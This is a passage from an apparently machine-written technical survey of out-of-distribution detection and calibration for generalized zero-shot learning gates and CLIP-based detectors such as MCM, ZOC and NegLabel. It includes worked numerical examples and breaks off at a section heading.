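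The usual convention, which *OpenOOD v1.5* and *COOkeD* (2025) follow, counts a charcoal sketch of a cow as familiar whatever the classifier calls it. Averly and Chao proposed a different criterion, described in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024), that depends on whether the model's prediction is correct. The sketch should pass if the model labels it "cow" and be flagged if the model labels it "zebra". *ImageNet-OOD* calls this goal failure detection, as opposed to new-class detection. Failure detection is closer to what most users want, but replacing the classifier can change whether the same sketch should be flagged, and nobody in deployment knows which predictions are correct.

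Sometimes a system should flag an image even though its class is on the list. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that a shift can make the task ill-posed. If a photograph is so overexposed that a cow can't be told from a horse, no classifier should be expected to answer. There is no agreed point at which a change stops being harmless and makes the task ill-posed. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes identifying the kind of shift instead of giving a single flag, since a system might clean up a noisy image but discard one with a different kind of shift.

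A two-way GZSL gate should accept every image of a seen class, however strange it looks, because only the seen expert can give the right label. Flagging a shifted image makes sense only when the system can also abstain or ask a person.

### Do class-trained scores measure novelty at all?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li et al., 2025) argues that many detectors don't measure the probability that an input came from outside the training distribution. These detectors use a classifier trained only on familiar classes. Some measure how far an input is from the training examples in the classifier's feature space, and others use its class scores to measure how unsure it is about which familiar class to choose. The dogs that landed among the cats in the paper's feature-space experiment are one example of how these measures can differ from that probability.

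Detectors that rely on class scores both reject familiar images and accept OOD ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so a good classifier is unsure which label to give even though the image is familiar. Detectors that used this uncertainty separated such photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. They also did no better than chance on OOD pictures of striped textures, because the classifiers were as confident about those as about familiar images. Across 14 models, the average FPR95 of such detectors was over 60%.

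Features may contain the information needed to detect OOD inputs without showing which part to use. Li and colleagues used OOD images, which a real detector wouldn't have, to choose the most useful directions in feature space. This raised the AUROC of a Gaussian distance detector by more than 10 points on average. But on one model, the directions that worked best for new ImageNet-like classes made detection worse for textures and nature photographs, so tuning a detector on one kind of OOD input can make it worse at detecting another.

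They also tested an "anything else" output. They trained a network with keyboards and porcupines as its two familiar classes, and cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then detected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. ASE's imaginary classes likewise help only if they resemble the unlisted classes that turn up. Another remedy, training a classifier to be uncertain on a set of outliers, reduced its accuracy on familiar classes whose appearance had shifted by more than 10%.

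As the earlier example with two bell curves showed, even a perfect model of the familiar data isn't enough. A closer fit can actually hurt. When Li and colleagues deliberately made a Gaussian model of ImageNet features fit less well, its OOD detection improved. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) gives the best possible score as

s(x) = p_ood(x) / p_id(x)

where p_ood and p_id are the densities of OOD and familiar inputs. This holds whether the OOD inputs are new classes, corrupted images or images from another domain. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, likewise defend such ratios as a principled method and not just a patch for density models.

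The criticism applies only partly to GZSL gates, because descriptions of the unseen classes provide a rough estimate of the numerator. If a system's class scores behaved like log densities, calibrated stacking's max f_u − max f_s would approximate the logarithm of this ratio. For unlisted classes, a detector has nothing to estimate the numerator from, so it has to assume something about them. ASE assumes that they lie close to the listed classes. If a detector instead assumes that they are spread evenly through feature space, the numerator is constant and the ratio ranks inputs in the same order as a density gate. That assumption depends on the choice of features, because a distribution that is even in one feature space may be uneven after the space is stretched.

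Some of the failures in the wider literature have simpler causes. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) also reports a gap between ordinary detectors and ones given OOD data, but it identifies a benchmark whose "OOD" set included one of the trained classes. Correcting this raised AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. One of Li and colleagues' examples is also debatable. They count it as a failure that a language model trained on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, accepted over 95% of the pairs in another collection, SNLI. But both collections use the same three labels for how the sentences in a pair are related, so accepting the SNLI pairs is correct under the usual convention for appearance shift.

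Class-trained detectors don't always fail, as Müller and Hein's results on nature photographs show. But a gate trained on seen classes can't determine which kind of unfamiliar input it is getting.

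## Why does the gate's calibration fail when classes or their frequencies change?

A gate can rank inputs well and still send many of them to the wrong expert, because its threshold and probabilities suit the conditions it was tuned for. Later, the unseen classes may differ from those used for tuning, inputs from unseen classes may become rarer, or the seen classes may look different. These changes cause different errors, and correcting one error can leave the others in place or make them worse.

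### A better curve and a worse threshold

The first problem occurred in COSMO when its unseen expert was f-CLSWGAN. The table compares Atzmon and Chechik's reproduction of f-CLSWGAN alone with COSMO built on top of it.

| Dataset | AUSUC: alone | AUSUC: COSMO | Unseen / seen accuracy: alone | Unseen / seen accuracy: COSMO | H: alone | H: COSMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 46.1 | 55.9 | 53.6 / 67.0 | 64.8 / 51.7 | 59.6 | 57.5 |
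| SUN | 22.0 | 21.0 | 40.1 / 36.0 | 35.3 / 40.2 | 37.9 | 37.6 |
| CUB | 34.5 | 35.6 | 45.1 / 55.5 | 41.0 / 60.5 | 49.8 | 48.9 |
| FLO | 53.1 | 58.1 | 58.1 / 73.2 | 59.6 / 81.4 | 64.8 | 68.8 |

On the animal dataset, COSMO raised AUSUC by almost 10 points but lowered H by 2. Unlike AUSUC, H depends on the threshold set by cross-validation. Atzmon and Chechik plot the full curves in their supplement and describe COSMO's as equal to or better than the baseline's on all four datasets, although its area on SUN is slightly smaller. Better settings were therefore available on the animal dataset, but tuning on held-out classes did not find them.

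The chosen setting sent too many animals to the unseen expert, which raised the score on unseen classes by 11 points but lowered it on seen classes by 15. On SUN and CUB, COSMO instead favoured the seen classes more than the baseline did, so no standard adjustment would have fixed all three datasets.

A gate can rank inputs better than another and still get a lower H. In an invented example, a new gate's novelty scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for seen animals and on 3 for the real unseen ones. With perfect experts, the best threshold is 1.5, halfway between the centres, where the gate routes 93% of each group correctly. But the gate was tuned on held-out animals that are close relatives of the seen ones, and their scores centre on 1.5, so tuning puts the threshold at 0.75. At that threshold, the gate correctly routes 99% of the real unseen animals but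 only 77% of the seen ones, for an H of 87. An older gate separates the groups by only 2.5 and has an AUROC of 0.96, against 0.98 for the new gate, but at its best threshold it gets an H of 89.

The opposite mismatch is just as easy to produce. If the held-out classes centre on 3 and the real unseen ones on 1.5, tuning sets the threshold at 1.5 and the gate misses half of the unseen inputs. The cerulean warbler, for example, looks much like a seen species, so a gate tuned on more distinctive birds would probably classify most cerulean warblers as seen.

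Retraining COSMO's experts after training its gate may be a second source of mismatch. On the animals, the seen expert grows from 27 classes to 40. If the correct class has a raw score of 4 and every other class has 0, its softmax probability is 0.68 with 27 classes and 0.58 with 40. A gate that learned to associate low confidence with unseen classes would send more seen animals to the unseen expert. That fits the result on the animals but not the one on CUB, where the seen expert grew from 100 classes to 150 and the system favored seen classes.

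Tuning on held-out classes is still much better than not tuning. In *From Classical to Generalized Zero-Shot Learning*, Le Cacheux, Le Borgne and Crucianu (2018) chose the constant γ of calibrated stacking this way for eight zero-shot methods. They held out some seen classes and a fifth of the remaining training images, and kept the γ that gave the highest H on the two sets together. Average H on the real test classes rose from 28.2 to 56.7 on AWA2 and from 28.5 to 41.1 on CUB.

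The procedure was less reliable on aPY, a dataset of only 32 object and animal classes, with people in a third of the images. One method, DeViSE, scored 55.2 on the held-out classes and 29.0 on the test classes. These scores appear to measure accuracy among unseen classes only, so some of the drop comes from choosing among 12 classes instead of five. Le Cacheux and colleagues also blame differences between the held-out and test classes, which made it hard to find good settings. They averaged over three choices of held-out classes, which reduces the effect of any one unrepresentative choice but can't correct for a difference that all three share.

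Detection benchmarks rarely expose such errors. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) object that the usual metrics take little account of the threshold, and propose one that penalises poor separation between the scores of seen and unseen inputs. A wider gap makes a misplaced threshold less likely to cause errors, but measuring the gap requires real unseen inputs.

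### When unseen inputs become rare

In the standard test sets, unseen classes make up 57% of AWA2 images, 63% of CUB images and 36% of SUN images. Their share is probably much smaller in deployed systems, since the seen classes are often the most common ones. H doesn't reflect this difference, because it gives seen and unseen accuracy equal weight whatever their shares.

COSMO's results on CUB show how much the share of unseen classes can matter. With LAGO as the unseen expert, COSMO's tuned setting gets 57.8% on seen species and 44.4% on unseen ones. The seen expert alone gets 72.8% and 0%. If 1% of birds were from unseen species, COSMO at that setting would name about 57.7% of all birds correctly, and the seen expert alone about 72.1%. At this setting, the gate would improve overall accuracy only if more than a quarter of the birds were from unseen species. A different threshold would do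 better at 1%, but tuning for H wouldn't select it.

If the gate's probabilities are calibrated on data in which a share π of inputs is unseen, Bayes' rule gives the correction for a different share π′ in deployment.

1. The odds that an input x is unseen are the product of two factors, one for how x looks and one for how common unseen inputs are:

p(unseen|x) / p(seen|x) = [p(x|unseen) / p(x|seen)] × [π / (1 − π)]

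2. Assume that seen inputs still look as they did, and so do unseen ones. The first factor then stays the same, and only π changes.
3. Dividing the new odds by the old odds cancels the first factor, which leaves

new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

Suppose a gate calibrated with 50% unseen inputs gives a photograph a 0.9 probability of being unseen, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of inputs in service are unseen, those odds must be multiplied by 1/99. The new odds are 9/99, or about 0.091, so the probability is 0.091/1.091, or about 0.08.

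| Gate's p(unseen), calibrated at 50% | Correct value at 10% unseen | Correct value at 1% unseen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The threshold of a hard gate should therefore be raised from 0.5 to 0.99. A soft gate should use the corrected values as its weights.

On a logarithmic scale the correction is a constant, here −4.6. Chao and colleagues suggest reading γ as the prior likelihood that an input is from an unseen class. If a method's class scores were log probabilities, going from 50% unseen inputs to 1% would mean lowering γ by 4.6. In COSMO, it would mean lowering the bias b by 4.6 divided by the gain g, so with g = 2, the earlier example's b would fall from 0.10 to −2.20. In practice the constants in both systems are set to maximise H, so these amounts are only a rough guide.

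*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) gives the same correction for any number of classes. It multiplies each class's probability by the class's new share divided by its old share, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The paper's example of this kind of change, called label shift, is a disease outbreak in which more people are ill but the illness causes the same symptoms as before.

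The assumption that p(x|class) stays fixed is harder to defend for a gate, because "unseen" covers several classes. If the unseen inputs used to be mostly horses and are now mostly dolphins, p(x|unseen) has changed, even though horses and dolphins each look the same as before. A correction that treats seen and unseen as two groups is then wrong. Correcting for each class separately can account for the change, but it requires a calibrated probability and a share of the inputs for each unseen class.

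### One alarm in ten

Most alarms are also false when unseen inputs are rare, even if the gate's detection rates stay the same. At its FPR95 threshold, COSMO's best gate for animals wrongly flags 5% of seen inputs and catches 54.5% of unseen ones. The table applies those rates to 10,000 inputs.

| Share unseen | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are correct | Unseen inputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
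| 50% | 2,725 | 250 | 92% | 2,275 |
| 10% | 545 | 450 | 55% | 455 |
| 1% | 55 | 495 | 10% | 45 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 500 | 1% | 5 |

When 1% of inputs are unseen, the gate would raise nine false alarms for every correct one and still miss 45 of the 100 unseen inputs. Even if it caught all 100 at the same threshold, it would still raise 495 false alarms, so only 17% of its alarms would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct at the present detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.55%. A stricter threshold on the same gate could lower the false alarm rate that far, but the gate would then catch fewer of the unseen inputs.

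### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of how far stated probabilities are from observed frequencies. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, describe it for classifiers, where it compares confidence in the chosen label with accuracy. For a gate, the same calculation is:

1. Sort the inputs into bins by their stated p(unseen).
2. In each bin, find the average stated probability and the share of inputs that are really unseen.
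3. Take the absolute difference between the two, and average these differences over the bins, weighting each bin by its number of inputs.

ECE = Σ_j (n_j / n) |observed share in bin j − average stated probability in bin j|

Imagine a gate that gives only two values, 0.1 and 0.9, and is perfectly calibrated when half of its inputs are unseen. It gives 0.9 to 90% of unseen inputs and to 10% of seen ones. This is what happens with 10,000 inputs if 1% are unseen:

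| Stated p(unseen) | Inputs | Really unseen | Observed share | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8,920 | 10 | 0.1% | 0.088 |
| 0.9 | 1,080 | 90 | 8.3% | 0.088 |

ECE rose from 0 to 0.18, although neither the gate nor the animals' appearance changed. AUROC is 0.90 in both cases. The 8.3% matches the figure Bayes' rule gave for a stated probability of 0.9.

A low ECE doesn't make a gate useful. A gate that gave every input a probability of 0.01 would have an ECE of zero here but detect nothing. For this reason, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a paper on recalibrating language models that grade other models' answers, relies mainly on log loss and the Brier score (the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome). It also notes that ECE with fixed bins can be badly biased and depends on how the bins are drawn.

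### What a temperature can't correct

Temperature scaling is the most common way to reduce ECE. It divides a finished classifier's raw scores by a temperature T, as COSMO does with its seen expert's scores:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the value that maximizes the likelihood of the correct labels on some held-out examples. A T below 1 makes the probabilities more extreme and a T above 1 makes them less extreme, but the order of the classes stays the same.

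Temperature scaling divides a two-way gate's log odds by T. This leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged and keeps higher probabilities above 0.5, so no temperature can turn 0.9 into the 0.08 that would be correct when unseen inputs are rarer. That correction requires adding a constant to the log odds. Alexandari and colleagues found that, even without any shift, temperature scaling on CIFAR-10 left the average predicted share of each class systematically wrong, and that adding a constant for each class largely removed the bias.

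With two classes, their version reduces to Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an offset. COSMO's gate already has both parameters, as a gain and a bias, but Atzmon and Chechik tuned them to maximize H instead of likelihood.

Examples of seen classes alone can't calibrate the gate. If every example is from a seen class, the maximum-likelihood offset pushes p(seen) to 1 for every input. Seen examples can calibrate the seen expert, by matching its confidence to its accuracy on photographs of seen classes. But that expert's accuracy on unseen classes is zero, so any confidence above zero is too high there, whatever the temperature.

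### Familiar classes under new conditions

Even the seen expert may become miscalibrated when the appearance of the inputs changes. Recent studies have tested this thoroughly for ordinary classifiers. They measure the calibration of class confidences and don't include a seen/unseen gate, but a gate like COSMO's takes such confidences as input.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as a different hospital scanner, a new stain for tissue samples, or drawings in place of photographs. For single models, the best calibration methods included some irrelevant images in their calibration data. Adding photographs of textures, about one for every ten ordinary calibration images, improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks, even for mammograms. Temperature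 scaling with these textures did at least as well as a newer method designed for shifts.

On several tasks the textures made calibration worse on familiar data, probably because they raise the temperature. This lowers confidence everywhere, which corrects overconfidence but harms calibration where the model isn't overconfident. The textures also tended to worsen calibration for ensembles, which average the predictions of several models. Roschewitz and colleagues recommend applying ordinary temperature scaling to each model in an ensemble before averaging. Classifiers fine-tuned from large pre-trained models, including CLIP, were better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch.

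Temperature scaling can also worsen calibration on corrupted images when a model starts out underconfident. Hekler and colleagues tested three image models from the early 2020s (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA), and all were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE on these photographs from 0.094 to 0.016. But image corruption lowers accuracy more than it lowers confidence, and scaling removed the underconfidence that had helped offset this. EVA's ECE was 0.018 higher with scaling than without it at the second-worst level of corruption, and 0.034 higher at the worst. The underconfidence wasn't dependable either. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ConvNeXt and BEiT on pictures of skin lesions, calibration got worse as the corruption increased, as it had in older models.

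*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent of these studies and has the clearest negative result. The researchers trained a small classifier on top of each of 16 image encoders to label satellite images, fitted temperatures on 400 clear images per dataset, and then added simulated cloud. At the middle of five cloud levels, the average ECE of encoders pre-trained on satellite or aerial images was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after it. For encoders pre-trained on ordinary photographs, it rose from 0.241 to 0.251. An alternative classifier based on Gaussian processes roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud, but its ECE on clear images was three times as high (0.108 against 0.036).

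Dropping the least confident 10% of predictions raises accuracy on clear images, but Lehmann and colleagues found that this benefit shrank to nothing as the cloud thickened, and became a loss for the most overconfident encoders. Under the heaviest cloud, the models averaged 15% accuracy but still assigned high confidence to their predictions.

Cloud causes problems for a gate whether or not it lowers the seen expert's confidence. If the expert stays confident, the gate correctly sends it a clouded image of a known class, but the expert's answer is often wrong and nothing flags the error. If confidence falls, the gate may mistake the image for one of an unseen class and send it to an expert that doesn't have the right label. Lehmann and colleagues suggest monitoring the encoder's features instead, since these do change under corruption. It isn't yet known whether that leads to better-calibrated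 predictions, and a gate based on features might also classify every clouded image as unseen.

### Calibrating during training

One proposal for GZSL builds calibration into training. Liu, Long and colleagues (2018), in *Generalized Zero-Shot Learning with Deep Calibration Network*, start from the observation that a network trained on seen classes is overconfident about those and undecided about the unseen ones. Their network (DCN) compares each image with the descriptions of all classes, and trains on seen images with the loss

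L + λE

L is the ordinary classification loss over the seen classes. E is the entropy of the image's probabilities over the unseen classes, and λ sets its weight. For a picture of a cow, reducing L raises the probability of "cow" among the seen classes, while reducing E concentrates the unseen-class probabilities on one class, such as "horse". This is meant to make each seen image pull the most similar unseen class towards it. Both sets of probabilities use a temperature throughout training.

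| Version | Animals: unseen | Animals: seen | Animals: H | CUB: unseen | CUB: seen | CUB: H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither temperature nor entropy term | 17.2 | 84.7 | 28.6 | 26.5 | 52.5 | 35.2 |
| Temperature only | 17.2 | 84.7 | 28.6 | 25.9 | 65.8 | 37.2 |
| Both (DCN) | 25.5 | 84.2 | 39.1 | 28.4 | 60.7 | 38.7 |

On the animal dataset, the temperature did not improve H. The entropy term raised H by more than 10 points, but unseen accuracy was still nearly 60 points below seen accuracy. LAGO with calibrated stacking had a higher H on both datasets (54.5 and 47.9). The systems differ in more than calibration, but subtracting a well-chosen constant seems at least as effective as the more elaborate training.

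*SDM-Net* (2019) points out that the entropy term rewards confident predictions even when they aren't sensible. A picture of a squirrel should lean towards "rat", but the term is just as low if the network confidently matches the picture to "dolphin". Because the term trains the network to make confident predictions on seen images, it might also interfere with a gate like COSMO's, which relies on the unseen expert behaving differently on those images.

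Liu and colleagues evaluate their Deep Calibration Network (DCN) almost entirely on accuracy. They show histograms in which the temperature makes the probabilities less extreme, but they don't report a calibration error. The method assumes that descriptions of the unseen classes are available during training and that each seen class has a meaningful nearest neighbour among them. It doesn't account for changes in the share of inputs that come from unseen classes.

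### Estimating the unseen share from unlabelled traffic

The prior correction needs the new share π′, and unlabelled inputs can supply an estimate of it. Alexandari and colleagues use a procedure that Saerens and colleagues published in 2002:

1. Start with the old share as the estimate.
2. Correct every input's probability for the current estimate, using Bayes' rule as above.
3. Average the corrected probabilities. The average is the new estimate.
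4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

When 1% of the traffic is unseen inputs, the estimates for the gate that gives only 0.1 and 0.9 start at 0.50, fall to 0.19, 0.09, 0.06 and 0.05, and eventually reach the correct 0.01. Alexandari and colleagues proved that the procedure always reaches the best-fitting shares. In their tests on handwritten digits, small photographs and eye scans, the procedure beat two newer methods once the classifier had been calibrated with an offset for each class.

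*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that convergence to the true class shares requires a completely calibrated classifier, and that the method also assumes the classifier is reasonably accurate. Calibration is difficult for a GZSL gate because it can only use held-out classes as stand-ins for unseen ones, so an error from those classes carries over into the estimated share.

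A simpler method, a two-class version of one that Alexandari and colleagues tested, counts alarms and doesn't need calibrated probabilities:

unseen share = (alarm rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

With COSMO's rates and 1% unseen inputs, the alarm rate is 5.495%, and the formula gives (0.05495 − 0.05) / (0.545 − 0.05) = 0.01. But if a new camera raises the actual false alarm rate from 5% to 6% without anyone noticing, the estimate becomes 3%, three times the real share. If the false alarm rate falls to 4% instead, the estimate is −1%. Even with all the rates exactly right, an estimate from 10,000 inputs has a standard error of about half a percentage point. Such estimates can detect a drop in the unseen share from 50% to 10%, but are much less useful for telling 1% from 2%.

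Unlisted classes add a more basic problem. *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (2022) defines a setting in which the known classes look the same as before, their shares may change, and one new class may appear. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data*, point out that the shares in this setting can't be determined without further assumptions. If more of the incoming images look like cows, there may be more cows or a new animal that looks like a cow, and unlabelled images fit both explanations equally well. Their solution assumes a particular mathematical form for how the class densities are related.

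*Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (2021) describes a method that suits a gate better because it needs only labelled seen inputs and unlabelled traffic. The method looks for a threshold above which almost every input is from a known class. If 40% of known seen inputs score above it, and 36% of the traffic does, then about 0.36/0.40 = 90% of the traffic is seen. The other 10% includes both unseen and unlisted classes. The estimate is wrong if unseen inputs also score that high, as the cerulean warbler might. If 1% of 10,000 inputs are unseen, the standard error would be about 1.2 percentage points, which is larger than the unseen share itself.

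### Fresh labels

The system's owner can avoid most of these assumptions by having people label a random sample of recent inputs as seen or unseen, then refitting the slope and offset of Platt scaling to those labels. The sample reflects the current share of unseen inputs, the real unseen classes and the current cameras. The calibration still depends on future inputs resembling the sample, and a good fit alone does not provide a formal guarantee.

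The number of labels needed depends on how rare unseen inputs are. If they make up 1% of inputs, finding 100 of them takes about 10,000 labels. At COSMO's rates, the gate would raise alarms on 550 of those 10,000 inputs, and labelling only the alarms would find 55 unseen inputs. It would provide no information about the other 45, which the gate accepted along with 9,405 seen inputs. A random sample of 1,000 accepted inputs would contain only about five of them.

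It takes even less work to reuse the old labels and give more weight to calibration inputs that resemble the new traffic. According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, this requires that an input of a given appearance have the same chance of each label as before, and that the old data cover every region where new inputs fall. Reweighting might therefore handle a gradual change in lighting, but not an unseen animal that falls in a region where the calibration set has no examples.

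New labels also change which classes are unseen. Once people have identified a few dozen horses, "horse" has training examples and can move to the seen list. The remaining unseen classes may be closer to the seen ones than horses were, or further away, in which case the threshold needs tuning again.

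## How do image-text models detect unfamiliar images?

A GZSL system learns from labelled photographs of its seen classes, so a new set of classes requires new training. Image-text models such as CLIP can sort pictures among a list of class names typed by an operator, without further training. These models have no clear set of seen classes, which changes what a gate has to decide.

### Matching a picture with names

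CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder that map pictures and texts into the same space. OpenAI trained them on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. Training moves each picture towards its own caption and away from the other captions. Classification then takes three steps:

1. Put each name on the list into a sentence, such as "This is a photo of a cow".
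2. Compute the cosine between the picture and each sentence.
3. Return the name with the highest cosine.

Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP* that this procedure gives every picture a name from the list, even if none fits. If the list is "cow", "horse" and "zebra", a picture of a platypus will get one of those three names.

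All three listed animals are unseen classes by GZSL standards, since the operator supplies their names but no examples. However, CLIP's training captions almost certainly mentioned them, and platypuses too. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) defines a picture as unfamiliar if its class isn't on the operator's list, which is now the usual definition for such models.

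Miyai and colleagues call a detector zero-shot if it uses no images of the listed classes, either in training or when it classifies.

### Maximum concept matching

Ming and colleagues' method, maximum concept matching (MCM), uses only the listed names. If s_i is the cosine between the picture and the sentence for class i, and τ is a temperature, the score is

S(x) = max_i exp(s_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j/τ)

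A high score means the picture probably belongs to one of the listed classes. Even a zero-shot detector needs some pictures from those classes to set the usual 95% threshold.

This is the familiar highest softmax score, applied to cosines. In ordinary classifiers, the softmax can make detection worse because training has already pushed one class's score far above the rest. CLIP's cosines are much closer together. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, give typical values of about 0.3 for a matching text and 0.1 for a mismatch. With so little variation, and with τ = 1 as in most of Ming and colleagues' tests, the score is approximately

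S(x) ≈ exp(s_max − s_mean) / K

where K is the number of names, s_max is the highest cosine and s_mean is the average. MCM therefore measures how far the best match stands above the average match. With the 1,000 ImageNet classes as the list, using s_max alone gave an average FPR95 of 69.1% on four OOD datasets, while MCM's was 42.7%. On a list of pet breeds, s_max alone did slightly better (0.1% against 1.7%), perhaps because a picture of one cat breed matches the names of other cat breeds well too, which raises the average.

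The approximation also shows that the score isn't a probability that the picture belongs to the list. With 1,000 names, a best cosine of 0.30 and an average of 0.10, the score is 0.00122. A picture that matched every name equally well would get 0.00100. If the operator added 100 names and the average stayed the same, the 0.00122 would drop to 0.00111, so the operator has to reset the threshold whenever the list changes.

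Longer and more varied lists make detection harder. The four OOD datasets contain nature photographs (iNaturalist), scenes (SUN and Places) and textures. Average FPR95 on them was 0.3% with a list of ten ImageNet classes, 32.6% with 100 and 42.7% with all 1,000. With a list of 196 car models, it was 0.1%, because few of the OOD images resemble cars.

CLIP seems to detect unfamiliar images better with text than with image features alone. Ming and colleagues fitted one Gaussian per ImageNet class to the image features and got an average AUROC of 0.731, compared with 0.908 for MCM, which also uses text. The real gap may be smaller, because they didn't rescale the features to length 1, and Müller and Hein later found that rescaling helps this kind of detector.

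### Names from outside the list

MCM uses only the listed class names. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) also gave CLIP the names of the outlier classes. A GZSL gate has the same information about its unseen classes, but operators rarely know the names of outlier classes in advance. When the paper instead used phrases such as "the opposite of cat", AUROC was only 0.719 with CIFAR-10 as the list and CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, as the outliers. It was 0.614 with the two sets swapped.

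Esmaeilpour and colleagues' method, ZOC, generates candidate names for each picture. A text generator, trained on captioned photographs, writes a description of the picture from CLIP's image features. At each position in the description, ZOC keeps several of the most likely words, so that the candidates are varied. CLIP then compares the picture with the listed names and the candidates together, and the novelty score is the total probability of the candidates:

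S(x) = 1 − Σ P(y|x), summed over the listed names y

In one of the paper's examples, the picture shows a boat, and the list contains only other names, such as "airplane" and "dog". The candidates don't include "boat" either, but some of them fit the picture better than any listed name does, so ZOC correctly flags the picture as unfamiliar.

Ming and colleagues object that the generator can produce words that overlap with the list. For a picture of a dog, it might produce "puppy", which would take probability away from the listed name "dog". ZOC also does badly on long lists. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that its average FPR95 with the 1,000 ImageNet classes is 85.2%, about twice MCM's. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the generator can't produce useful candidates when the list already covers so much.

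### Ten thousand negative labels

Jiang and colleagues' own method, NegLabel, uses one large set of extra words for every picture. It takes tens of thousands of nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a database of English words, and uses CLIP's text encoder to measure how close each one is to the listed names. The 10,000 words furthest from the list become the negative labels. The score is the listed names' share of the total:

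S(x) = Σ_listed exp(s_i/τ) / [ Σ_listed exp(s_i/τ) + Σ_negative exp(s_j/τ) ]

In an invented example, the list is "cow", "horse" and "zebra", the negative labels are "river", "beak" and "teapot", and τ is 0.05. A photograph of a platypus in a stream has these cosines:

| Word | Cosine | exp(cosine/0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| cow | 0.20 | 54.6 |
| horse | 0.14 | 16.4 |
| zebra | 0.12 | 11.0 |
| river | 0.24 | 121.5 |
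| beak | 0.22 | 81.5 |
| teapot | 0.09 | 6.0 |

The listed names add up to 82 and the negative labels to 209, so the NegLabel score is 82/291 = 0.28. MCM uses only the listed names, and its score is 54.6/82 = 0.67. The next table compares the platypus with three other photographs.

| Photograph | Cosines: cow, horse, zebra | Cosines: river, beak, teapot | MCM | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow (listed) | 0.30, 0.20, 0.18 | 0.12, 0.10, 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
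| Half-hidden cow (listed) | 0.22, 0.19, 0.16 | 0.13, 0.11, 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| Platypus (unlisted) | 0.20, 0.14, 0.12 | 0.24, 0.22, 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Donkey (unlisted) | 0.20, 0.28, 0.25 | 0.10, 0.09, 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.96 |

MCM gives the platypus a higher score than the half-hidden cow, so any threshold low enough to accept the cow also accepts the platypus. The negative labels separate the two easily.

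They do the same job as the described unseen classes in a GZSL gate. Rearranging the NegLabel score gives

log[(1 − S)/S] = log Σ_negative exp(s_j/τ) − log Σ_listed exp(s_i/τ)

When τ is small, the largest term dominates each sum, and the right-hand side is close to (max s_negative − max s_listed)/τ. This is calibrated stacking's novelty score, with negative labels replacing the unseen classes and listed names replacing the seen ones. For the platypus, the exact value is 0.93 and the approximation is 0.80. Unlike a GZSL system, NegLabel never returns an extra word as its answer, so "river" can help reject a platypus without being a correct name for it.

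The donkey gets an even higher NegLabel score than the cow. Adding "donkey" to the negative labels would fix this, but the method favours words far from the listed classes, and "donkey" is close to "horse". NegLabel is therefore better at detecting distant classes than close relatives of the listed ones.

Jiang and colleagues use a simple model to explain why so many negative labels are needed. Suppose that each label matches a listed picture with probability 1% and an unlisted one with probability 1.2%. With 100 labels, the average number of matches is 1 for listed pictures and 1.2 for unlisted ones, a difference too small to notice when the standard deviation is about 1. With 10,000 labels, the averages are 100 and 120, and the difference is twice the standard deviation of about 10. This assumes that the labels match independently, which is optimistic because a picture that matches "river"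 probably matches "stream" too. More labels also produce more accidental matches with listed pictures. To limit the effect of these matches, NegLabel divides the labels into groups, computes a score for each group and averages the scores.

Researchers are still changing how they choose the words. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that simple rules miss relationships in meaning, and corrects for the bias of sampling from an unreliable pool of words. *NegAS* (2026) uses a language model to generate candidates and applies the idea to object detection. As written, its rule ranks each candidate by its lowest similarity to any listed name, so if the list includes both "horse" and "teapot", "donkey" could qualify because it is unlike "teapot", even though it is close to "horse".

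### Removing the true name

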